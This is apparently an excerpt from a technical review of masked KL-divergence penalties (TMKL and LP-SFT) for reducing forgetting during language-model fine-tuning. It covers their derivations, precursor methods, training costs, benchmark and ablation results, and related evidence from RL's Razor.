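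Some of the exact ties may come from rounding. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, neighbouring probabilities on a plateau tend to differ by factors of about 0.88 or 0.78, which are e^(−1/8) and e^(−1/4). Storing logits as 16-bit numbers produces regular steps like these. Rounding can turn a near tie into an exact one, which would make the clusters look sharper than they were before rounding, but it wouldn't create plausible alternatives where there were none.

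Plausible alternatives are common, but most positions don't have several. Wang and colleagues note that N₁ is 2 or less at most positions. They also counted alternatives at 87,151 positions in the Qwen3-4B base model's solutions to 300 maths problems. Among the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position, they found a total of 40,227 non-target alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, which is fewer than one for every two positions.

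The study also found that instruction-tuned models generally had more plateaus of orders 1 to 5 than their base models, so useful training can change how many continuations a model gives substantial probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that a penalty should protect the relative preferences among alternatives and let their total probability fall. The entropy study supports the premise that base models have such preferences. It doesn't test the claim that losing them is a main cause of forgetting, which needs evidence from fine-tuned models.

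### Local-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning

LP-SFT consults the base model only once, before training starts:

1. Run the base model over the training text and store the ten highest logits at each position, with the tokens they belong to.
2. During training, remove the target from the stored list if it is there, which leaves nine or ten alternatives.
3. Apply a softmax to the stored logits of those alternatives, and another to the fine-tuned model's current logits for the same tokens.
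4. Compute the forward KL divergence between the two results, multiply it by λ and add it to cross-entropy.

The default is λ = 1, as in TMKL. A list of ten tokens is long enough for the small plateaus and for the cluster of positions where any digit fits. A longer list should usually make little difference, because forward KL weights each token by its base probability, which is small for lower-ranked tokens.

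A list whose length varied with N₁ would make the penalty zero at many positions. Where N₁ is 2 or less, the list would hold at most two tokens. If one of them is the target, removing it leaves at most one alternative. A single alternative has a share of 1 in both models whatever its actual probability, so the penalty is zero.

Unlike TMKL, LP-SFT's penalty also has no gradient on tokens outside its short list, and it doesn't constrain the list's combined probability. Suppose the base model divides 0.8 among ten sensible alternatives and gives a nonsense word almost nothing. A fine-tuned model could move most of that 0.8 to the nonsense word, and the penalty would stay at zero as long as the ten alternatives kept their proportions. Cross-entropy doesn't specifically encourage this, but changes in the shared weights could cause it. TMKL would penalise it heavily, since the nonsense word is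 part of its non-target distribution.

### Why removal alone is not enough

LP-SFT modifies a KL penalty on a list of tokens by removing the target and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues worked out the effect of each combination of these two changes by finding the target probability at which the gradient on the target's logit is zero. In their numerical example, a plateau of order 3, the base model gives a probability of one third each to the target and two alternatives, the fine-tuned model keeps all its probability on those three tokens, and λ is 1.

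| Target token | Probabilities on the list | Target probability at zero gradient | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Rescaled | 1 | 1.00 |
| Kept | Rescaled | (1 + λs) / (1 + λ/ρ) | 0.67 |
| Removed | Not rescaled | 1 / (1 + λM) | 0.60 |
| Kept | Not rescaled | (1 + λq) / (1 + λL) | 0.67 |

Here L is the base model's total probability for the list, including the target, M is its total without the target, s is the target's share of L, and ρ is the fine-tuned model's total probability for the list. If the list covers the whole vocabulary, L is 1 and the formula for keeping the target without rescaling becomes the ceiling of the full KL penalty.

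Removing the target without rescaling gives the lowest value. Over the whole vocabulary, that version of the penalty equals parts (ii) and (iii) of the full divergence. Part (ii) keeps falling as the other tokens gain probability, so by itself it would push the target's probability towards zero. In the full KL penalty, part (i) counteracts this by rewarding probability on the target, and the two balance at the base model's value. Removing the target also removes part (i), so only cross-entropy opposes part (ii).

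The resulting ceiling over the whole vocabulary is 1/(1 + λ(1 − q)), which is lower than the full penalty's ceiling for any q between 0 and 1. With q = 0.1 and λ = 1, it is 0.53 compared with 0.55. Deleting the target from the sum therefore makes the conflict with cross-entropy slightly worse, but the rescaling removes the conflict.

Xu and colleagues also tried TMKL without rescaling and recognised that part (ii) brings the conflict back. They describe this version as part (ii) plus part (iii) without its factor of 1 − q, but the factor remains in their derivation. Unrescaled TMKL therefore also gives less weight to the shape of the distribution where the base model gave the target a high probability.

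A value of 1 in the table means that the penalty doesn't limit the target token's probability. The trained model won't necessarily become certain, because training usually stops well before that point and many contexts in a real dataset have more than one continuation.

### Earlier methods that separated the target

The masked penalty was used in image classification before it was used in language-model fine-tuning. In image classification, the correct label for a picture corresponds to the target token, and the other labels form the non-target distribution. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a penalty with almost the same formula as TMKL, also to prevent forgetting.

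In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the results. A phone with mostly pictures of cats and dogs will train its copy to recognise those well, but the copy may get worse at recognising lorries. Lee and colleagues simulated this by dividing a standard set of images unevenly among 100 devices. After training on a device, the model's accuracy improved on the classes common there and dropped significantly on the rare ones. Averaging the copies did not restore the lost accuracy.

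Their method, FedNTD, adds a penalty to cross-entropy on each device. It removes the correct label from the predictions of the local model and of the shared model that the local model started from, rescales the remaining probabilities, and takes the forward KL divergence between them. The penalty has no gradient on the correct label. The shared model has the same role as the base model in TMKL, though FedNTD also allows a temperature, which TMKL doesn't use.

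Lee and colleagues also explained why they chose the non-target part. Over a device's whole dataset, it gives more weight to the classes that are rare on that device, while the target part of the KL divergence weights each class by how common it is there. A picture of a cat can thus help preserve the model's ability to recognise lorries. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues cite this work.

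They instead cite *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2022), which splits the KL divergence into a target and a non-target part to train small image classifiers from large ones. Zhao and colleagues identified the non-target part as the main reason that matching a teacher's output probabilities works. In ordinary distillation, this part is multiplied by 1 − q, where q is now the teacher's probability for the correct label. A good teacher is confident about most pictures, so the factor is usually small. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggested that the pictures the teacher predicts well are also the more useful ones to learn from, so the factor suppresses the non-target part where it could help most. Their method therefore weights the two parts separately. TMKL drops the factor for a similar reason, although it is meant to preserve a model's own knowledge, not to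 train a student from a better model.

Xu and colleagues name a later image-classification method, *NTCE-KD* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2024), as the closest to their own. It reduces the correct label's logit instead of removing it. The largest reduction lowers the teacher's logit for the correct label to that of its strongest competitor. If the correct label is "cat" and the teacher's logits are 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 3 for "lorry", this reduction lowers the 8 to 5 and also subtracts 3 from the student's logit for "cat". The method averages the KL divergences computed with the full reduction, half of it and none.

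Xu and colleagues overstate the case when they call their rescaling mathematically equivalent to this step, apart from the target's own entry. The correct label still takes part in every comparison, so NTCE-KD still has a gradient on it. The two would be equivalent only if the reduction were infinite.

Researchers had already applied the split to models that produce text one token at a time. *Decouple Non-parametric Knowledge Distillation For End-to-end Speech Translation* (2023) separates target and non-target tokens at each step of a speech translation system's output. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation for Autoregressive Language Models* (2024), Zhong, Ding and colleagues derived the identity for language models, with the same factor of 1 − q, and credited Zhao and colleagues with the idea.

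Zhong and colleagues studied why larger teachers sometimes produce worse students. They trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model to imitate teachers of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and had GPT-3.5 score its answers relative to reference answers. With the largest teacher, the student scored 60.4 when trained on the non-target part of the loss alone and 48.3 when trained on the target part alone. Larger teachers were more confident, so the factor 1 − q tended to be smaller, which gave less weight to the more useful non-target part.

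The effect of the target part depended on how confident the teacher was. On the half of the tokens where the largest teacher was most confident, adding the target part to the non-target part cut the score from 60.0 to 44.7. On the other half, it raised the score from 59.9 to 61.5. The method therefore drops the factor everywhere and leaves out the target part only for the confident half. TMKL, by contrast, never uses the target part of the KL divergence, but a fine-tuned model also gets information about the target from cross-entropy on the training text.

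In an appendix, Xu and colleagues write that they know of no earlier use of this split for next-token prediction, but the work by Zhong and colleagues predates theirs by more than two years. In the main text, Xu and colleagues claim more narrowly to be the first to use the split for LoRA fine-tuning without replay, and none of this earlier work contradicts that. TMKL and LP-SFT add the combination of a language model, a masked penalty and the model's own earlier state as the reference.

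The same algebra works for a group of tokens. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a distillation loss that separates the teacher's most likely tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. One term compares the total probability that the teacher and student give to this group, and another compares how they divide it within the group. LP-SFT removes the target and keeps only the comparison within the group. It omits the comparison of totals, which a student needs in distillation, because the total must be free to change so that the target's probability can rise.

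### Training cost

Both methods add work only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as one trained with cross-entropy alone. TMKL uses the base model's predictions at every step, which takes one extra forward pass. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on a single GPU, this raised the time per step from 1.62 to 1.91 seconds (18%) and peak memory from 26.4 to 29.0 gigabytes (10%). The full KL penalty took 1.92 seconds and 29.1 gigabytes, so masking the target adds no further time or memory.

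A separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 15 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so the two models probably shared one set of frozen weights, as LoRA allows.

LP-SFT does nearly all of its extra computation before training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B with LoRA on 30,000 examples, using eight A100 processors. Storing the base model's top ten logits took 25.0 GPU-hours, and training then took 120.2, compared with 120.0 for cross-entropy alone. The first run therefore took about 21% more GPU time than ordinary fine-tuning. Later runs with the same base model and data can reuse the stored logits and take almost no extra time, which helps developers who want to try several values of λ.

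Storing only the top ten logits per position makes this practical. The training examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so there were at most about 61 million positions. At two bytes per logit, storing logits for the full vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens would take up to 19 terabytes. The top ten logits and their token numbers take less than 4 gigabytes.

In the same comparison, ASFT, which uses the full KL penalty and keeps the base model running throughout training, took 238.4 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as cross-entropy. This is a far larger increase than the 19% that Xu and colleagues measured for a full KL penalty at 7B. The extra time needed to run the base model evidently depends heavily on the model's size and how the software divides it among processors, so LP-SFT's stored logits could save much less time in another set-up.

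## How much forgetting the penalties prevent

In the papers that introduced them, TMKL and LP-SFT both prevented most of the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused in Qwen models. LP-SFT helped Llama-3.1-8B much less. A full KL penalty did nearly as well as a masked one in most direct comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from having some penalty on the output distribution, masked or not.

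### Perplexity on general text

Xu and colleagues compared TMKL with cross-entropy alone on two models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3,000 worked maths solutions from OpenR1-Math, a dataset that came out after the model, and Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 biomedical documents from PubMed. Each run made three passes over the data. To measure forgetting, they compared perplexity on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and LAMBADA (short narrative passages) before and after fine-tuning.

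They ran every comparison with LoRA and three of its variants (DoRA, SineLoRA and RandLoRA), using three random seeds for each. The ranges in the table cover all four methods.

| Model and training data | Method | Change in WikiText perplexity | Change in LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, maths | Cross-entropy | +23% to +37% | +20% to +42% |
| 0.5B, maths | TMKL | +2% to +4% | +0.4% to +2% |
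| 7B, biomedical | Cross-entropy | +15% to +20% | +25% to +33% |
| 7B, biomedical | TMKL | −2% to +0.1% | −0.5% to +0.7% |

The larger model learned slightly less in exchange. With LoRA, its perplexity on unseen biomedical text fell from 7.18 to 6.43 under cross-entropy and to 6.55 under TMKL, so TMKL achieved about 85% of the improvement seen with cross-entropy.

Both models already predicted their fine-tuning text fairly well before training. The 0.5B model had a perplexity of 3.2 on the maths text and 16.5 on WikiText, and the 7B model had 7.2 on the biomedical text and 8.7 on WikiText. The results are therefore little evidence about fine-tuning on text the base model can hardly predict, such as text in a language it has barely been trained on.

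Xu and colleagues chose λ = 1 using perplexity on WikiText and LAMBADA, the same datasets they used to report forgetting. This could make the method look better than it is. But they also measured how well the models predicted reference answers to trivia questions, solutions to school maths problems, solutions to programming tasks, and French translations of English sentences. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made these predictions about 10% to 29% worse. With TMKL, all of them stayed within 1.5% of the base model.

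The same λ also worked on other model families. Training on PubMed with cross-entropy raised the two perplexities by 17% to 38% in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. TMKL kept them within 2% of their starting values.

TMKL did less well with three further LoRA variants, which Xu and colleagues tried once each on the 0.5B model:

- PiSSA starts training from the largest components of the base weights, so it disturbs the model more. WikiText perplexity rose by 136% with cross-entropy and still rose by 47% with TMKL.
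- AdaLoRA reduces its rank during training and had too few steps to settle. The model got worse at predicting maths with or without the penalty, and TMKL only cut the rise in WikiText perplexity from 73% to 67%.
- VeRA trains about 0.33 million values, compared with LoRA's 35 million. It caused no measurable forgetting, so the penalty had nothing to prevent.

The PiSSA result may depend on the model. Training Phi-3.5-mini with PiSSA on the same maths data raised WikiText perplexity by 19% with cross-entropy, but left it 3% below the base model's with TMKL.

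### The training recipe

Much of the forgetting in the 0.5B experiments came from a high learning rate. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised WikiText perplexity by 6.0 at the standard learning rate of 0.0005, but by only 2.4 at 0.0001, so lowering the rate avoided 60% of the forgetting without a penalty term. The run at 0.0001 also learned the maths text better.

TMKL still helped at the lower learning rate, where it cut the rise in WikiText perplexity from 2.4 to 0.2. Across four learning rates and four LoRA ranks, it prevented 85% to 92% of the rise. The absolute benefit is smaller with gentler training settings because they cause less forgetting.

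Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) found no such forgetting in an independent experiment on biomedical text, reported in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Janus-Pro-7B, a model that handles both text and images, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a reverse KL penalty with λ = 0.5. Perplexity fell from 12.8 to 8.7 on unseen PubMed text and from 13.7 to 11.9 on WikiText. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 48.1%.

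The penalty was probably not the main reason the model forgot so little. When Colasurdo and colleagues trained the same model on poetry, its general abilities stayed close to the base level even without the penalty (λ = 0), apart from a small dip on one visual test. They conclude that LoRA itself limited the forgetting, and that the penalty mainly helped the model learn the new material. Most of their results come from a single seed.

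### Solving problems after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested whether models fine-tuned with LP-SFT could still solve problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on three datasets: UltraFeedback (61,000 general instructions), Magicoder (75,000 coding tasks) and NuminaMath (100,000 maths problems). They then tested each model on MATH-500 and AIME (maths), MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (programming), and MMLU.

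Each maths and programming test has two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 81%. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others scores 10% on both. A high pass@k means the model can still reach a correct solution on many problems, even if it usually gives a wrong one.

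The table shows the average of all nine scores. In the last three columns, the first number is for cross-entropy and the second is for LP-SFT.

| Model | Base model | UltraFeedback | Magicoder | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.65 | 53.31 → 58.79 | 54.86 → 60.41 | 60.35 → 61.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.79 | 57.31 → 63.49 | 60.72 → 63.94 | 65.85 → 66.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.42 | 33.20 → 33.91 | 35.43 → 36.00 | 38.52 → 39.31 |

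LP-SFT had the higher average in all nine cases, but five of the differences were below one point. Wang and colleagues used only one seed, so chance could explain any one of these five. The averages also mix forgetting with learning, because they include tests of programming, which Magicoder teaches, and maths, which NuminaMath teaches. On those tests, the base models had a different prompt format from the fine-tuned ones, so the comparison with the base column is only approximate.

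MMLU is a cleaner measure of forgetting, since every model had the same prompt format and none of the datasets is mainly about general knowledge. Cross-entropy lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and LP-SFT lowered them by at most 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.6 to 4.7 points with cross-entropy and 2.5 to 3.2 with LP-SFT. LP-SFT thus prevented most of the small loss in the Qwen models but less than half of the larger loss in Llama.

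Llama also did worse at maths with LP-SFT on two of the three datasets. After training on NuminaMath with LP-SFT, it solved 25.4% of MATH-500 problems on the first try, compared with 31.7% after cross-entropy. Its pass@16 was also lower, at 66.2% against 70.0%. The base model solved only 8.6% on the first try, so it had much more maths to learn than to forget. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger base models have more reliable preferences among alternatives. If so, the penalty preserved less reliable preferences in Llama.

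A further test used Qwen3-14B, trained on a mixture of the three datasets. Its average score fell from 66.79 to 58.55 with cross-entropy and to 65.32 with LP-SFT. MMLU fell by 2.6 points with cross-entropy and by 0.5 points with LP-SFT. LP-SFT therefore prevented about 82% of the drop on both measures.

The largest test used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-72B on 30,000 UltraFeedback examples. Cross-entropy lowered the average score from 63.45 to 54.04, while LP-SFT raised it slightly to 63.76. ASFT, which combines a full KL penalty with a reweighted cross-entropy term, lowered it to 61.07. ASFT had higher pass@1 than LP-SFT in both programming tests but lower pass@10, so its answers were more often right on the first try but less varied.

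### The collapse of plausible alternatives

Wang and colleagues also checked whether LP-SFT preserves the alternatives it is meant to protect. They used the base models' own solutions to 300 maths problems and counted an alternative as collapsed if its probability fell from at least 5% before fine-tuning to less than 0.1% after. After training on UltraFeedback, 3.7% to 13.3% of alternatives collapsed with cross-entropy, depending on the model, compared with 0.8% to 1.8% with LP-SFT.

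About 70% of alternatives collapsed with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which concentrates training on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 was almost the same after Dynamic Fine-Tuning (37.8%) as after cross-entropy (38.7%), but its pass@16 was 59.6%, compared with 79.2% after cross-entropy. This suggests that the model had lost many of its less likely ways of reaching a correct answer.

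Collapse explains less of the forgetting under cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues expect cross-entropy to preserve pass@1 while reducing pass@k, because it suppresses alternatives but not the main answer. However, when Qwen3-14B was trained on UltraFeedback, pass@1 fell by 12.9 points and pass@k by 8.0, averaged over the four maths and programming tests. LP-SFT reduced these losses to 5.5 and 1.9 points. It prevented a larger share of the loss in pass@k, which fits the proposed mechanism, but the loss of alternatives doesn't obviously explain why the model's most likely answers also got worse.

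### How much masking adds

These comparisons with cross-entropy don't separate the effect of masking from the effect of having a penalty. Separating them requires running the full and masked penalties under the same conditions, which Xu and colleagues did on the 0.5B model with λ = 1 and one seed. The table gives the share of the rise in perplexity under cross-entropy that each penalty prevented.

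| Adapter | Full KL: WikiText | TMKL: WikiText | Full KL: LAMBADA | TMKL: LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 85% | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| SineLoRA | 86% | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| RandLoRA | 90% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| DoRA | 85% | 88% | 94% | 95% |

Masking adds two or three percentage points on WikiText and at most two on LAMBADA, where the full penalty is slightly better with SineLoRA. These differences could partly be chance, since TMKL's WikiText result with LoRA had a standard deviation of four points in the separate three-seed runs. On unseen maths text, the full penalty matched or slightly beat TMKL (with LoRA, its perplexity was 2.86 and TMKL's was 2.87), so its ceiling on the target token's probability did no visible harm here.

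TMKL's small advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than from masking. Besides removing the target, TMKL strengthens the penalty by dropping the factor 1 − q, where q is the base model's probability for the target. When Xu and colleagues masked the target but kept the factor, the LoRA figures fell to 80% on WikiText and 89% on LAMBADA, below those of the full KL penalty, and SineLoRA showed the same pattern. Masking alone reduced protection, and dropping the factor more than made up for it. A full KL penalty with a slightly higher λ might have done as well as TMKL.

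This makes sense because masking removes the parts of the KL divergence that resist a rise in the target's probability. Those parts limit how freely the model can learn, but they also hold it closer to its starting point.

In LP-SFT's ablation, masking plays a somewhat larger role. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with four versions of a penalty on the ten most likely tokens, and compared the versions by their average on the same nine scores.

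| Training loss | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 53.31 | 71.56 |
| Penalty with target kept, not rescaled | 57.49 | 72.20 |
| Penalty with target kept, rescaled | 57.17 | 72.35 |
| Penalty with target removed, not rescaled | 56.77 | 72.14 |
| Penalty with target removed, rescaled (LP-SFT) | 58.79 | 72.62 |

The simplest penalty, which neither removes the target nor rescales the probabilities, accounts for 4.2 of LP-SFT's 5.5-point gain over cross-entropy. Doing both adds the other 1.3 points. On MMLU, it adds 0.4 of a total gain of 1.1. Doing either alone lowers the average slightly, which agrees with the earlier calculation that removing the target without rescaling leaves the penalty in conflict with cross-entropy.

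These two ablations suggest that keeping the outputs close to the base model provides most of the protection, whether or not the penalty includes the target. Masking the target might matter more at higher penalty weights or on less familiar text, where the full penalty puts a lower ceiling on the target's probability, but neither group reports a matched comparison under those conditions.

### A discrepancy in the full KL results

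Xu and colleagues report a second, much worse set of results for the full KL penalty. In their comparison with published methods, it prevents 73% of the rise in WikiText perplexity and 71% of the rise in LAMBADA perplexity, compared with 85% and 94% in the matched comparison. Both comparisons use the same model, data and adapter.

They explain the difference by saying that they tuned λ for the comparison with published methods but not for the matched comparison, and that tuning gains about 12 points. Tuning should improve the result, but the tuned figures are worse, by 12 points on WikiText and 23 on LAMBADA. They tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and their entry in the comparison with published methods is labelled λ = 1, the same value as in the matched comparison. The lower figures are averages over three seeds and the higher ones come from a single seed, but the 23-point gap is far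 larger than the variation they report between seeds.

For LoRA, masking's advantage is one to three points in the matched results and 16 to 24 points in the others. The matched results seem more credible because they follow the same pattern across four adapters, and because an unmasked penalty also provides most of the benefit in LP-SFT's ablation.

### Direction, rescaling and list length

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the KL divergence made more difference than masking. With the target removed, forward KL prevented an average of 92% of the rise in perplexity on the 0.5B model, reverse KL prevented 58%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, prevented 78%. All three runs used λ = 1 and a single seed.

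Using the same λ doesn't make these penalties equally strong. For small changes, forward and reverse KL are almost equal, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about a quarter as large. The Jensen–Shannon penalty may therefore have done worse only because it was weaker. The result supports forward KL over reverse KL more strongly than over Jensen–Shannon.

Rescaling had a smaller effect. With LoRA and no rescaling, TMKL prevented 84% of the rise on WikiText and 94% on LAMBADA, almost exactly as much as the full KL penalty did.

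The penalty consistently prevented more forgetting without the factor 1 − q. In three-seed tests with all four adapters, the version without the factor prevented 92% to 94% of the rise on average, compared with 70% to 77% for the version with it. In the single-seed LoRA test, the result with the factor at λ = 1 fell between the results without it at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, as expected if the factor mainly weakens the penalty.

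Wang and colleagues varied the number of protected alternatives and got an average of 58.79 with the ten most likely tokens and 59.01 with the whole vocabulary. The whole-vocabulary version uses essentially the same loss as TMKL, so this is also the closest available comparison between the two methods. With only one seed, the difference is too small to show which is better, but the short list takes much less storage. Varying the list's length with the effective number of candidates at each position gave a lower average, 57.74, because it often left no alternatives to compare.

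### Penalties on the weights

Older methods try to reduce forgetting by limiting changes to the model's weights instead of its outputs. Xu and colleagues compared TMKL with three of these methods and with STABLE, which uses the full KL divergence to decide whether to accept an update. They used LoRA on the 0.5B model and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Method | What it limits | WikiText rise prevented | LAMBADA rise prevented |
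|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | All changes to the weights | 14% | 17% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Changes to weights it estimates to be important | 24% | 26% |
| O-LoRA | Overlap with the updates for earlier tasks | 41% | 40% |
| STABLE | Updates that move the outputs too far | 68% | 67% |
| TMKL | Changes to the non-target distribution | 89% | 95% |

EWC was at a disadvantage in this test. It normally estimates which weights matter for the old abilities from data that uses those abilities. Xu and colleagues had ruled out old data, so they estimated importance from 1,000 samples of the new maths text. EWC therefore protected the weights that matter most for predicting the new data, which may not be the ones the model's general English depends on.

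The O-LoRA result is also hard to interpret. O-LoRA is designed for a series of tasks and keeps each update separate from earlier ones, but Xu and colleagues report its result on a first task, where there are no earlier updates.

EWC prevented far more forgetting than a KL penalty when it had suitable data. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its average on eight general benchmarks from 66.8 to 55.8. The average was 65.1 with EWC, which used 10,000 general instruction examples to estimate the importance of each weight, and 57.8 with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. All three models translated about equally well.

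The KL penalty in that comparison had λ = 0.05, a twentieth of TMKL's default, but the low weight probably isn't the whole explanation. Scholz and colleagues had earlier tried a range of weights on a one-billion-parameter model. For almost every setting of the other methods, including KL, some setting of EWC gave both better translations and less forgetting. They didn't test a masked penalty.

Xu and colleagues' ranking applies when a developer has only the new examples. If the developer also has general instruction data, even from a public source, Scholz and colleagues' results support using it. They also found that a KL penalty on the new data can fail to prevent most of the forgetting, and they suggest this is because the penalty constrains the model only on translation prompts.

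### What perplexity cannot show

Perplexity is an average, so improvements on some tokens can hide losses on others. With TMKL, the 7B model's WikiText perplexity was up to 2% lower than the base model's, and Phi-3.5-mini's LAMBADA perplexity was 3% to 7% lower. The models predicted general text better overall, but their outputs on it had changed. Marek and colleagues define forgetting broadly enough to include any change in outputs on earlier data, so these changes still count.

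A rise in perplexity can also reflect a change of style rather than a lost ability. After Xu and colleagues trained the 0.5B model on maths with cross-entropy, it became about 22% worse at predicting reference solutions to school maths problems. The model may have become worse at maths, or it may have learned to set out its working differently. Checking the model's own final answers could distinguish the two, but the probability of a fixed solution can't.

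Conversely, fine-tuning can change a model's writing a lot without raising its perplexity. Colasurdo and colleagues compared text from their fine-tuned models with text from the base model using MAUVE, a similarity score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike. Models trained only on images scored 0.92 and 0.95. The model trained on PubMed scored 0.21, although neither of the standard measures, WikiText perplexity and MMLU accuracy, had got worse. Its writing was no further from human text than the base model's, so the change wasn't necessarily harmful.

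Broad benchmarks can miss losses of specific abilities too. Scholz and colleagues asked their translation models to use a formal or informal tone, change the grammatical gender, or make the translation longer or shorter. The average score for following these requests fell from 71.1 to 32.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 35.3 with EWC and 32.1 with the KL penalty, even though the EWC model had kept almost all of its general benchmark performance. For example, the EWC model used the informal "contigo" when asked for a formal Spanish translation.

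LP-SFT's evaluation avoids some of these problems because it checks the answers models produce. Most of TMKL's evidence comes from perplexity or the probability of reference answers, although Xu and colleagues also found that an instruction-tuned model largely kept its instruction-following and refusal scores.

The evidence for both methods also comes from a single round of fine-tuning, but developers often train a model more than once. Colasurdo and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on Welsh text and then on anime images, continuing with the same LoRA weights. During the image round, the KL penalty covered only the image outputs. WikiText perplexity rose from 12 to 230, and Welsh perplexity rose from 9.6 to 4,634, compared with 40.7 for the base model.

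They then repeated the image round with an additional KL penalty on the model's text outputs, measured on Wikipedia articles. This kept WikiText perplexity at 13.5, close to the base model's 13.7, but Welsh perplexity still rose to 169. The base model performed poorly on Welsh, so keeping the outputs close to the base model's couldn't preserve the Welsh learned in the first round.

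## Why a constraint measured on new data might protect old abilities

TMKL and LP-SFT compare the fine-tuned model with the base model only on the fine-tuning text, but the model needs its old abilities on other text. The definition of the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will keep them. Yet when Xu and colleagues trained a model on biomedical articles, without computing the penalty on any Wikipedia articles, the model's predictions on Wikipedia stayed about as good as before.

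The argument for expecting it has three premises:

- The same weights produce the outputs on new and old text, so a limit on how training changes one also affects the other.
- The distance the outputs move on new text indicates how far they move on old text.
- If the outputs move less on old text, the model loses fewer abilities.

The link between changed outputs on old text and lost abilities is the least doubtful of these. A model whose outputs on old text haven't changed has forgotten nothing, though outputs can change without any loss of ability, for example when only the writing style changes.

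### How the penalty reaches other text

The last layer of a language model shows how a penalty in one context can affect another. The network summarises the context as a vector h, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its output embedding. The token's logit is the dot product of the two. Let g be the gradient on the logits in a training context h, and η the step size. One step of plain gradient descent on the output embeddings then changes the logits in another context h′ by

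−η (h · h′) g

Most of the change carries over when h and h′ point in similar directions, and none does when they are at right angles. The penalty's gradient is part of g, so it carries over by the same factor as the cross-entropy gradient. If training on customer-service letters makes "all" less likely after "thanks for" in a novel, a penalty that makes "all" more likely in the letters also makes it more likely in the novel.

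This match is exact only for a single layer trained with plain gradient descent. Training also changes the deeper layers, which changes h itself, and the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately. The damage and the correction can therefore spread differently.

Sharing weights is not enough for a constraint on some outputs to protect others if the two kinds of output have little in common. In Colasurdo and colleagues' image training, a KL penalty on image outputs alone failed to protect the model's English, although both used the same LoRA weights.

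### Movement on the new task as a predictor

The best evidence that larger changes in a model's outputs on new data go with more forgetting elsewhere comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both methods on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, trying many training settings and using no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on six general benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost much more.

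To find out what predicts the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, and for an odd digit, any odd label did, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One fine-tuned version had to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. With reinforcement learning, the network could choose any correct label.

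For each measure of change, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounted for (R²). A perfect fit would have an R² of 1.

| Measure of change from the base model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
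| Weight changes (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Changes in hidden activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forward and reverse KL did almost equally well, so the results support measuring outputs instead of weights more clearly than they support choosing forward over reverse KL.

A high R² doesn't establish that movement causes forgetting, because a higher learning rate could increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also changed the labels. They calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model's, which removes the wrong labels and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the right ones. A network fine-tuned on labels drawn from it forgot even less about clothing than one trained by reinforcement learning. This fits the reasoning behind masked penalties, since forcing several acceptable answers into one damaged an unrelated ability more than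 keeping them in proportion did.

The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors of a least-squares quadratic fit always average zero, so this can't rule out a cause that the fit leaves out. They also say they don't know why larger movement on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

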